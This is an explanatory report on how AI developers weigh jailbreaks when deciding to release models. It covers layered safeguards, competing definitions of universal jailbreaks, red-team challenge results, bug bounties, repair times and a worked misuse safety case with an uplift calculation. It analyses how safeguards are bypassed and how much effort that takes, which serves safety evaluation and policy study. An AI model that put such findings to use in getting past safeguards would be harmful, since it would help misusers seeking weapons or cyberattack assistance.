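# Existence, universality and findability of jailbreaks in decisions to release AI models

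## What a jailbreak is and what a release decision can ask about it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets it to do something its developer built safeguards to block. The systems discussed here are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The knowledge that makes such a model useful to a chemist or a network administrator can also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, so developers add safeguards against misuse to their most capable models.

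A developer has to decide whether to release a new model, to whom, and with which safeguards. By then it usually knows or assumes that some prompts will get past those safeguards. Published arguments for release therefore depend on how much harmful behaviour one technique unlocks, how hard the technique is to find, and how much the unlocked behaviour adds to what an attacker could already do.

### The layers between a user and a harmful answer

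FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, defined safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) as the technical measures that stop a model from producing dangerous output even when someone deliberately tries to extract it. Developers also count their rules about accounts and access as safeguards, and they use several layers of safeguards together.

The innermost layer is the model's own training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable destructive or unauthorised actions, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials, according to the model's system card (the April 2026 document describing its tests and safeguards).

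Classifiers are separate automated systems around the model that read requests or outputs and block harmful ones. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. The company first sorts possible uses into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permissible, and a middle group that might be permissible but bears on the threats it worries about. It then generates artificial prompts and answers for each group and trains language models on them to tell harmful exchanges from permitted ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies the kind of threat in the response and blocks the high-risk kinds.

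Offline monitoring examines conversations that have already happened. It cannot stop an answer before it reaches the user, but the developer can use a slower and more accurate system because no user is waiting on it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that month, says the company keeps customer data from the model for 30 days so that it can study and fix jailbreaks.

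Account enforcement targets the person using the model. OpenAI may send an account that passes certain risk thresholds to automated or human review, and can then restrict, suspend or ban it. Access rules determine in advance who gets which version of a model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders help that ordinary users do not get. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners.

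A prompt can defeat one layer of a system's safeguards and still be stopped by another. OpenAI reported that persistent expert testers could make GPT-5.5 itself fail on biological requests, but that a classifier identified the relevant attacks and the final configuration blocked all the serious ones OpenAI had verified. Although this is the developer's own account, it shows why a screenshot of a model failing in a laboratory is weak evidence of what a customer could obtain. OpenAI also expects fewer violations in real use than in its tests of the model alone, because those tests leave out the other layers. An attacker who needs answers over several weeks has to get past the live classifiers and also keep the account.

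### A hotel with three hundred rooms

A hotel manager worried about burglars can ask whether anyone could get into at least one room without the right key card. With three hundred doors, the answer is almost certainly yes, because a latch will be worn somewhere. She can also ask how many rooms one trick opens. A copied master card opens every room, whereas a worn latch exposes only one. Finally, she can ask who could find the trick, and how much time and skill it would take. A locksmith may need a week alone with the lock, or anyone may be able to learn the trick from an online video in two minutes. A sensible manager opens the hotel knowing that some latch is worn, but not if master cards are on sale in the street.

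A release decision can ask whether a jailbreak for the model exists (existence), how many kinds of task it works on (universality), and how hard it is to find (findability). The answer to one question does not necessarily settle the others. For example, a technique that anyone can copy from a forum may unlock only one trivial task, while one that unlocks a whole field may take specialists months to develop and never be shared.

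Whether a jailbreak exists depends partly on what counts as one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post of 30 June, Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A prompt that gets past the classifiers only within this margin has bypassed a safeguard but obtained nothing dangerous, and Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Widening the margin therefore creates more minor jailbreaks to find without making the model more dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. People also disagree about whether a given result is a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that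 Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak.

The case for caring about universality depends on harm requiring many answers from the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the safeguards on the company's Claude Opus 4 model were sufficient, assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A technique that yields one answer and then stops working would be of little use to such a person. The assumption could be wrong. Anthropic conceded in the same report that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough, and it defended the focus on long projects as a judgement about likelihood, with some uncertainty.

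The findability of a jailbreak depends on whether someone has already found it. The first person to discover it needs hours of work and skill, while anyone who copies it afterwards needs almost none of either. That is why Anthropic ranked publicly known universal jailbreaks, such as those an internet search for "jailbreak" would turn up, above jailbreaks that attackers develop themselves.

### What the attacker could do anyway

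The harm a jailbreak can do depends on uplift, which is how much more a malicious user can do with the model than with other available tools. A jailbreak that is universal and takes little effort may still not matter much if the model, without its safeguards, provides no information that a search engine wouldn't. Some jailbreak techniques also reduce uplift by making the model's answers vaguer or less accurate.

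Uplift is measured against a baseline, and Anthropic has used more than one. Its 2025 report counted harm relative to a world in which attackers had only the sorts of tools available in 2023. *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework* (2026) measured the gain over whatever tools an attacker can already use at the time of assessment, and *Redeploying Fable 5* explicitly counted weaker AI models among those tools. The 2025 report deals with weapons and the Fable 5 documents with cyberattacks, so the company has not contradicted itself. With a baseline of current tools, a developer can discount a jailbreak that gives attackers no more help than a rival's carelessly guarded model, which a baseline fixed in 2023 does not allow. The same jailbreak may also count for less each year as other models improve.

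### How universal is universal?

Developers and testers apply different standards for what counts as a "universal jailbreak", though they use the term as if it had one meaning. Four standards recur in the cases from 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic's 2025 report contains two of them, one in its description of the threat and one in its account of a public challenge. The challenge ran in February 2025 on an earlier set of classifiers, and VentureBeat reported at the time that participants had to beat eight levels on chemical weapons with one jailbreak. A third comes from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), which reports tests of four leading models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The fourth comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models for several developers. It examined GPT-5.5's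 cyber safeguards before release, and OpenAI summarised the result in the model's system card.

| Where the term appears | What one technique must unlock | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report, May 2025 | Most questions in a domain | Detailed, accurate and comprehensive, with the model's capability largely preserved |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | All eight questions | A passing score against a list of expected details |
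| Timm and colleagues (FAR.AI), July 2026 | More than 75% of harmful requests in at least one domain | Compliance with the harmful request |
| UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, as OpenAI summarised it | Every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied | Content that breaks OpenAI's policy |

In the challenge, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, and four completed all eight. The number who succeeded therefore depends on whether a jailbreak means getting one harmful answer or all eight.

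The percentage of requests a technique works on is also hard to convert into success on a full set, or the reverse. FAR.AI would list a technique that works on 76% of requests as universal, since that is just over its threshold. If we assume for simplicity that the technique succeeds or fails on each request independently, its chance of passing the challenge's eight requests in a row without a retry is 0.76 to the eighth power, or about 11%.

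In practice the challenge did allow retries, which shows that the two approaches also differ in what counts as one technique. Timm and colleagues fix the wording and settings of each attack and score exactly that, whereas participants in the challenge adapted a general strategy from question to question. Even those who had answered seven questions spent at least three more hours of active effort on the last. "Universal" in FAR.AI's sense therefore comes closer to meaning an attack that someone else could use without adapting it.

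On seven of the eight questions, the average passing answer in the challenge contained fewer of the expected details than the average answer from a helpful-only model (a version without refusal training). Anthropic thought this was largely because participants moved on as soon as they had passed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a later version of the classifiers, used a stricter standard that required all eight answers to be comparable in detail to those of an undefended model. No attack met this standard in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the safeguards). This is a strong result by that standard, but it does not rule out an attack that answered seven questions in full, or all eight with slightly too little detail.

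In February 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that he was disappointed by the goal of an earlier exercise, in which invited testers had to use one jailbreak to get answers to ten forbidden questions. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. Whether he is right depends on the threat. A partial jailbreak leaves an attacker stuck at the missing steps if the attack requires dozens of good answers, but if two or three would be enough, "no universal jailbreak found" is the wrong reassurance. The phrase therefore means little without the number of questions, the domain and the quality of answer required. When Anthropic stated in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, it described such a jailbreak as one that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", without specifying what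 fraction.

### Developers already assume that jailbreaks exist

Developers have largely conceded that jailbreaks exist, so they argue much more about how broadly a jailbreak works and how much effort it takes. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. It compared this with ordinary software, which is never immune to vulnerabilities, but added that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

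Anthropic had an interest in keeping expectations modest when it published that sentence, because it was bringing a model back from a government-ordered suspension. But it had taken the same position a year earlier, when it had no suspension to explain. When it announced its new protections in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and that the protections were not intended to address non-universal ones. In the longer report of that month, it rejected the reading that its policy requires safeguards to be 100% effective. On its page about the original classifier research, Anthropic noted that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years before and that it still was not aware of any fully robust deep-learning model in production.

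People outside Anthropic agree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways round the safeguards of leading models, though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing with most of the leading laboratories, Xander Davies gave a success rate of 100%. All of this is inferred from a long run of broken systems, which is why Anthropic writes "probably". None of it rests on the mathematical existence proofs that some theorists have offered.

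If every capable model has some working jailbreak, learning that a particular model has one does not help anyone decide whether to release it. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June 2026, when it objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. But a flaw that all models share could equally be a reason to release none of them. The argument works only for those who already accept releasing some models with imperfect safeguards, as every developer that sells access to such a model does.

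This implies that developers and governments do not change release decisions merely because an input that defeats the safeguards exists. The implication applies most directly to an existence claim, which states that such an input exists without producing it. Evidence against it would be a single clear case in which someone delayed, restricted or withdrew a model on learning only that a jailbreak existed, without considering what it unlocked, how hard it was to find or what it added to the tools already in circulation.

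## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: a release standard aimed at universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it knew of specific jailbreaks and assumed that others existed. Its own testers and the outside hackers it paid had found a small number of techniques that looked potentially effective against the new safeguards, and the company had a fix available for each. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, the redacted version of an internal document, explains why Anthropic thought the safeguards were good enough anyway. The argument starts from a rule the company had set for itself and ends with a forecast of how often a serious jailbreak would be publicly available.

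### The rule the model had to meet

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. The threshold relevant to Opus 4 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. It then needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consist of a security standard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a deployment standard against misuse by users.

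Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests, and several outside testers told Anthropic it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Under the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show the model was safely below it. Anthropic therefore activated ASL-3 as a precaution and kept the option of switching it off if later tests showed Opus 4 did not need it.

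The deployment standard requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Its seven criteria cover threat modelling, layered defences, red-teaming, quick repair, monitoring, trusted users and models hosted by other companies. The strictly worded red-teaming criterion requires testing to show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Because of the word "consistently", a single leaked answer would not by itself breach this criterion.

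### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret the standard in several ways. It rejected a numerical target because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks from which to calculate the risk. Instead, it set out to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone make and use these weapons, and to put significant obstacles in those paths.

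Anthropic defended this reading on the basis of the policy's text and history. The policy asks for quick repair and continuous monitoring, which would make little sense if no attack were ever supposed to succeed. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. The company understood the commitment as a promise to end that situation, and concluded that it had done so.

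The argument from the text shows that the policy never required perfection, but not how hard an attacker must have to work before an obstacle counts as significant. Anthropic's reading is less strict on this point than the red-teaming criterion. An attacker who needs a week of hard work to break the safeguards has met a significant obstacle, but is not "highly unlikely" to succeed if they have several months to spend. Anthropic also wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and it kept the details of its threat models internal to avoid encouraging attempts. Outsiders can check whether the published argument is coherent, but not whether the company picked the right paths.

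### Why months of guidance make universality matter

Anthropic based the threat model on consultations with Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and on a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It learned from them that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves one or more bottleneck steps. A novice would therefore have to keep asking new questions as things went wrong, so Anthropic assumed dozens of queries over weeks or months.

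An attacker in this position needs a jailbreak that works across questions, since otherwise they would have to invent a new one each time. It also has to leave the model's answers specific and correct, because a novice cannot tell which detail is wrong until an attempt fails. Anthropic calls a technique with both properties a "highly effective universal jailbreak". Both properties come in degrees, and more of either helps the attacker more.

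Non-universal jailbreaks are out of scope for the same reason, as is any single fact that is already easy to look up. Anthropic's example is the chemical formula of a nerve agent, which its measures are not meant to block, although they may do so incidentally.

### Seven ways to get prolonged help

Anthropic then went through seven ways in which someone might obtain guidance from the model for long enough to matter.

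| What the attacker does | Why Anthropic thought the risk low |
|---|---|
| Uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that is publicly known | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and the company expects to notice and fix them quickly |
| Finds a nonpublic one alone | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and other testers do |
| Gets a nonpublic one from someone else, perhaps on a black market | Sellers and buyers would all have to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it risks detection |
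| Exploits a trusted user's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets exempt users, monitors them and sets security requirements |
| Steals the model's weights | Security controls make this very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
| Uses a stolen copy that someone else has stripped of safeguards and passed around | The thief would have to steal the weights and then distribute the copy without Anthropic stopping it |
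| Gets substantial help from questions that look harmless | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this too |

Publicly known jailbreaks come first on the list because most AI models at the time relied only on refusal training, and anyone could look up a technique that defeated it.

Someone who steals the model's weights or an exempt customer's access key doesn't need a jailbreak, so preventing jailbreaks would not block every route to misuse. Anthropic had recently narrowed its commitment to protect against theft. According to its record of policy changes, a revision effective 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

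### What the human testers managed

The best evidence about effort comes from the four people who completed the public challenge on chemical weapons, out of 339 who passed its first question. Anthropic estimated that each spent at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50. An automatic grader gave participants feedback on their progress, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question.

A real attacker has no such grader and would often not know whether an answer was right, so in this respect the challenge was easier than a real attack. But 50 hours is only a little more than a working week, and Anthropic's threat model gives the attacker weeks or months, so the time required would not stop a determined person. The system is protected because so few people have the skill, and the 50-hour estimate comes from only four of them.

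This matters most for the attacker who finds a jailbreak alone. Anthropic argued that such a person would have to find it significantly earlier than everyone else who was looking, because the company fixes the jailbreaks that others report. That argument holds if different people tend to find the same weaknesses. A lone attacker who finds an unusual one could keep using it until someone else finds it too.

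In an earlier study of the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack them. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak that extracted answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's across most of the questions. That is roughly seven and a half hours for each person invited, less than a quarter of the 33 hours that the fastest successful participant needed in the public challenge. The comparison is rough, because the two groups attacked different systems and some of the 405 probably worked far longer than average while others didn't work at all. But if finding a universal jailbreak takes one skilled person a long continuous effort, many short attempts by different people are a weak substitute.

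Neither group attacked the system that Anthropic released. The production classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests by mistake. It acknowledged that they might therefore be less robust than the results suggested. Answers to some questions are also easier to extract than answers to others. At launch, Anthropic applied the classifiers only to biological weapons, a different domain from the one tested in the public challenge. Because few AI systems used classifiers of this kind in early 2025, the participants had little practice against them, an advantage that Anthropic did not expect to last.

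### Linking those results to the released model

Anthropic used automated tests to compare the release candidate with an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming without anyone identifying a universal jailbreak. The tests used attacks that had succeeded in bounty testing of an even earlier version of the classifiers. Anthropic kept only those that had elicited at least half the details that a helpful-only model gave. The earlier system blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, so about a quarter as many got through. Since the release candidate stopped more of the same attacks, it should resist human red-teamers at least as well as the earlier system did.

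The inference is reasonable for existing attacks. It is weaker for a new attack designed by someone with access to the new classifiers, because that attack is not in the test set. The percentage also counts every attack equally, although an attacker needs only one that works repeatedly. A figure of 1.7% does not show whether the attacks that got through were flukes or reliable techniques. The same limits apply to a second test, in which Anthropic combined known jailbreak methods with 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 examples and blocked 99.7% of them.

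Anthropic also checked whether the classifiers recognised dangerous biology. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP and 72.3% of those in VCT, two sets of test questions on hazardous science. Anthropic had not expected them to block everything, because both sets leave out the most clearly hazardous questions. The classifiers blocked 100% of the prompts from Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack.

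Anthropic also tested how much a successful jailbreak helps a novice. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had the safeguarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

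The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. The group with the jailbreak showed no statistically significant difference from the group that used only the internet, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks damage the model's answers as much as this one did. Still, the result supports measuring a jailbreak by the quality of the answers it produces, since this one got past the safeguards without detectably helping its users.

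### Paying for jailbreaks and repairing them

The argument for release also covers jailbreaks that appear afterwards. Anthropic pays outsiders to report them through a bug bounty program. In 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000, paying more for techniques that worked on more questions and produced better answers. If a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a top-quality universal jailbreak, the maximum comes to $520 an hour. This gives someone who might otherwise sell the technique or post it online a reason to report it. The incentive fails if a criminal buyer offers more, so Anthropic planned to monitor black-market prices.

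By February 2026 the maximum payment had risen to $45,000. In its Risk Report of that month, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic counted an average of more than 100 active hackers a month since the previous May. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions that the classifiers should block. The programme also pays for jailbreaks that work on only some of the questions, which encourages people to keep trying. Anthropic therefore pays to learn about non-universal jailbreaks, although its release standard does not require it to stop them.

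Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it can have language models write many variations on it and train the classifier to recognise them. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, split into two halves by date. After training on variations of the first half, the attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Mistaken blocks also became more common, rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

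Both halves came from the same red-teaming, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic noted that the method helps less against attacks unlike those used in training. The company expected ordinary adjustments to take one to ten days, but thought an attack exposing a fundamental weakness could require weeks or months of work on new defences.

### One day in five to ten

From all this, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is the closest the argument comes to a quantitative standard, and the published report contains no calculation to support it. Anthropic also did not convert the 50 hours of effort into a probability of harm, which some later safety cases try to do.

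The fraction of time that a working public jailbreak is available depends on how often new ones appear and how long each one lasts. If one appeared every 35 days and lasted five, a jailbreak would be available one day in seven. Jailbreaks appear less often if they are hard to find, and quick fixes shorten how long they last. If they become easy to find or slow to fix, the forecast can fail. A single public jailbreak that took 60 days to fix would use up 420 days' worth of a one-in-seven allowance.

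To see what the forecast is supposed to achieve, suppose that an attacker needs 30 days of guidance and that a jailbreak is available on one day in seven, at random. Collecting 30 usable days then takes 30 × 7 = 210 days on average. At one day in five it takes 150 days, and at one in ten it takes 300. A one-month project would then take five to ten months, during which the attacker has to learn each new technique and keep an account open while Anthropic looks for such attackers.

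The calculation assumes that the days on which the jailbreak works are scattered. A jailbreak that works for 30 days in a row and then fails for the next 180 also works one day in seven on average, but it would let the attacker finish in a month. A low average is therefore reassuring only if the jailbreak never works for long at a time.

It also assumes that the attacker needs 30 separate days. But one day of access might be enough to get a complete plan that the attacker can carry out without the model. If the attacker has access on one random day in seven, the average wait is a week, and the chance of getting at least one usable day within a month is 1 − (6/7)³⁰, or about 99%. With access one day in ten, the chance is still about 96%. Safeguards that make a month-long project take seven months would barely delay this attacker.

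Anthropic excluded threats from short interactions only "provisionally". It conceded that novices might be able to construct a plan that gave them a large advantage in a short time and then execute it over a longer period. But it argued that anyone with weeks or months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from a short interaction. It added that the classifiers try to block short requests as well, and that most jailbreaks seem to make the answers worse, but it was less sure of the protection against short interactions.

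In its own experiments, the group with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than the others after only two days. In a similar trial with Opus 4, which Anthropic summarised in the February 2026 Risk Report, people using the model without safeguards scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. So a short period of unrestricted access helps with planning. But every participant's work still contained critical failures, as one would expect if novices need to return for corrections. The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks would be weaker if a model got the plan right at the first attempt, because the attacker would have less reason to come back.

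Anthropic thought it very likely that it would notice if jailbreaks became available much more often than it had forecast, and that it could then consider costlier measures, such as additional layers of defence, more powerful classifiers, larger bounties and better infrastructure. The list did not include withdrawing the model, but the company described it as a list of possible actions rather than commitments.

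### How the forecast held up

Nine months later, Anthropic reported that it was not aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak against the new classifiers since May 2025. On this evidence, the forecast of one day in five to ten was too pessimistic. Anthropic's contractors who search hidden parts of the internet had found none in private circulation either, although the company admitted that they might have failed to get into the right places.

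Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned of through the bounty and outside red-teaming. It gave no repair times in the published version. Because these jailbreaks stayed private, the delays did not count against the forecast, but they would have if someone had posted one online. At the time of publication, Anthropic had fixed all but the latest jailbreak and was still working on that one. It kept selling the protected models in the meantime, which is direct evidence that the existence of a jailbreak did not by itself lead it to withdraw them.

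Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, which it had called an important backstop in 2025, because the results were not actionable enough. This leaves bounty hunters, other red-teamers and the outside searchers to report jailbreaks to it. Anthropic had also become a little less confident in its 2025 view that someone working alone was unlikely to find a highly effective universal jailbreak in time to use it. In February 2026 it called such a discovery "plausible", but said that extensive testing had found only a limited number of these jailbreaks and that many exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one might block others.

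Exemptions from the classifiers had meanwhile become numerous. One life sciences company could use up to 10,000, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Anthropic also offered a government product without the classifiers to people with American security clearances. In November 2025 it began approving individual employees at large organisations instead of whole organisations. Anthropic rated the overall risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

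A different kind of failure came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. In a footnote to the 2025 forecast, Anthropic had said that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful queries as a result, it would regard this as similar to a universal jailbreak being available, but worse. It expected such events to be rare. The footnote applies only if someone asked for something harmful and got it, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public. But the gap lasted about eleven months, including the month in which Anthropic published its favourable assessment, and the contractors affected would not have needed a jailbreak.

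### What became of the standard

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

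The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. For the industry, it recommends a strong case that safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The words "reliably" and "sustainably" keep the 2025 reasoning, since a technique that produces one answer and then stops working is neither reliable nor sustainable. For models that could help design novel weapons, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard, under which even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

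The consequence of falling short has changed most. In May 2025 Anthropic had promised not to deploy a model over the threshold without the required safeguards. Now it expects to meet its own industry-wide recommendation but cannot guarantee it, and will explain changes to its safeguards in its Risk Reports. It commits to delay where it has clear evidence of a lead in models that can automate AI research. In cases its commitments do not cover, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The promise to keep safeguards at least as robust as the first classifiers is useful, but that minimum stays fixed while the models become more capable.

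Anthropic now requires the ASL-3 safeguards it adopted as a precaution in 2025 for any new model about as capable as Opus 4 or more so. It judges capability mainly by automated tests and reserves the expensive trials with human participants for weaker models that might need less protection. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 all received the ASL-3 safeguards, although Anthropic remained uncertain how much danger any of them posed.

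Anthropic has also changed the classifiers repeatedly to make them more robust and cheaper to run. Before a significant change goes live, it generally holds a separate bounty to check that the new system still resists attack. The stronger result in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not prove that the four people who completed the public challenge would now fail, because that paper set a higher bar for a successful attack.

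The policy has never treated cyberattacks in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic listed them as a capability to investigate, without a threshold or required safeguards. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) found it odd that the company's August 2026 assessment still left them out of its core threat models. The post also predicts that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would change the threshold or otherwise get around it. By the time of the August assessment, Anthropic had faced its most public dispute over a jailbreak, which concerned the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable 5 and so fell outside the standard it had built for Opus 4.

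## A worked safety case: from red-team effort to estimated misuse risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to calculate how many attacks safeguards would prevent by making jailbreaks take longer to find. Anthropic, whose report came out the same month, May 2025, did not calculate this for its own safeguards, which made a jailbreak take a skilled person about 50 hours to find. The paper came from UK AISI, the research group Redwood Research, MIT and the training programme MATS. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose assistant would, without safeguards, give real help to someone trying to cause large-scale harm.

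### The threshold and the attacker

The developer first has to decide how much risk is too much. Company policies tend to use words such as "low" and "high", which the developer has to convert into a number, the threshold T. T is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year, so a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths. Clymer and colleagues leave the value of T to the developer.

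The attackers in the calculation are novices, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer needs a separate argument, based on expert judgement, that the assistant does not add significant risk in any other way, such as by helping a skilled team.

### Measuring the effort

Specialists write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the project. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer can use safer substitutes, but must show that the safeguards work equally well against both. Red-teamers then try to get answers. They may word requests however they like, split them up, and start with the easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).

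The developer plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled over time. It then combines and extrapolates these curves to estimate how long an attacker would spend evading the safeguards.

Account bans complicate the test, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore lets testers continue after an offence that would normally get them banned, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

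Repairs create a similar problem. The hypothetical developer repairs its safeguards every 24 hours by retraining them on the jailbreaks it knows about. A tester with a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request before the next repair, but experts in the example judge that a novice could use only about three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore makes repairs after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

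### Turning hours into attacks

If evading the safeguards takes more time than the answers save, experts can tell from the test results, without further calculation, that a jailbreak is not worth the trouble. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues built an "uplift model" that uses seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts | Threat experts |
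| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How attempts are distributed by the time attackers invest | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
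| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled | The red team |

The uplift U is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without it:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of different lengths. (The published formula for R(none) contains p_pre, evidently a misprint, since the baseline would then include the assistant's help.) One more equation brings in the red team's results:

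p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with an unguarded assistant makes r requests in time r/Q. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) longer.

The paper refers readers to a website for its parameter values, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, a success kills 1,000 people, and T is 100 expected deaths a year. The chance of success grows by 0.1 percentage points a month without the assistant and by 1 point a month with an unguarded one. Attackers need one answer a day, and each takes two extra days to extract, so they need three days to make one day's progress.

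| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success without assistant | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.33% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 1% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1.2% | 12% | 4% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.027** | **0.27** | **0.09** |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.243 successes a year, or 243 expected deaths. The guarded one adds 0.063, or 63 expected deaths, so the developer may release it.

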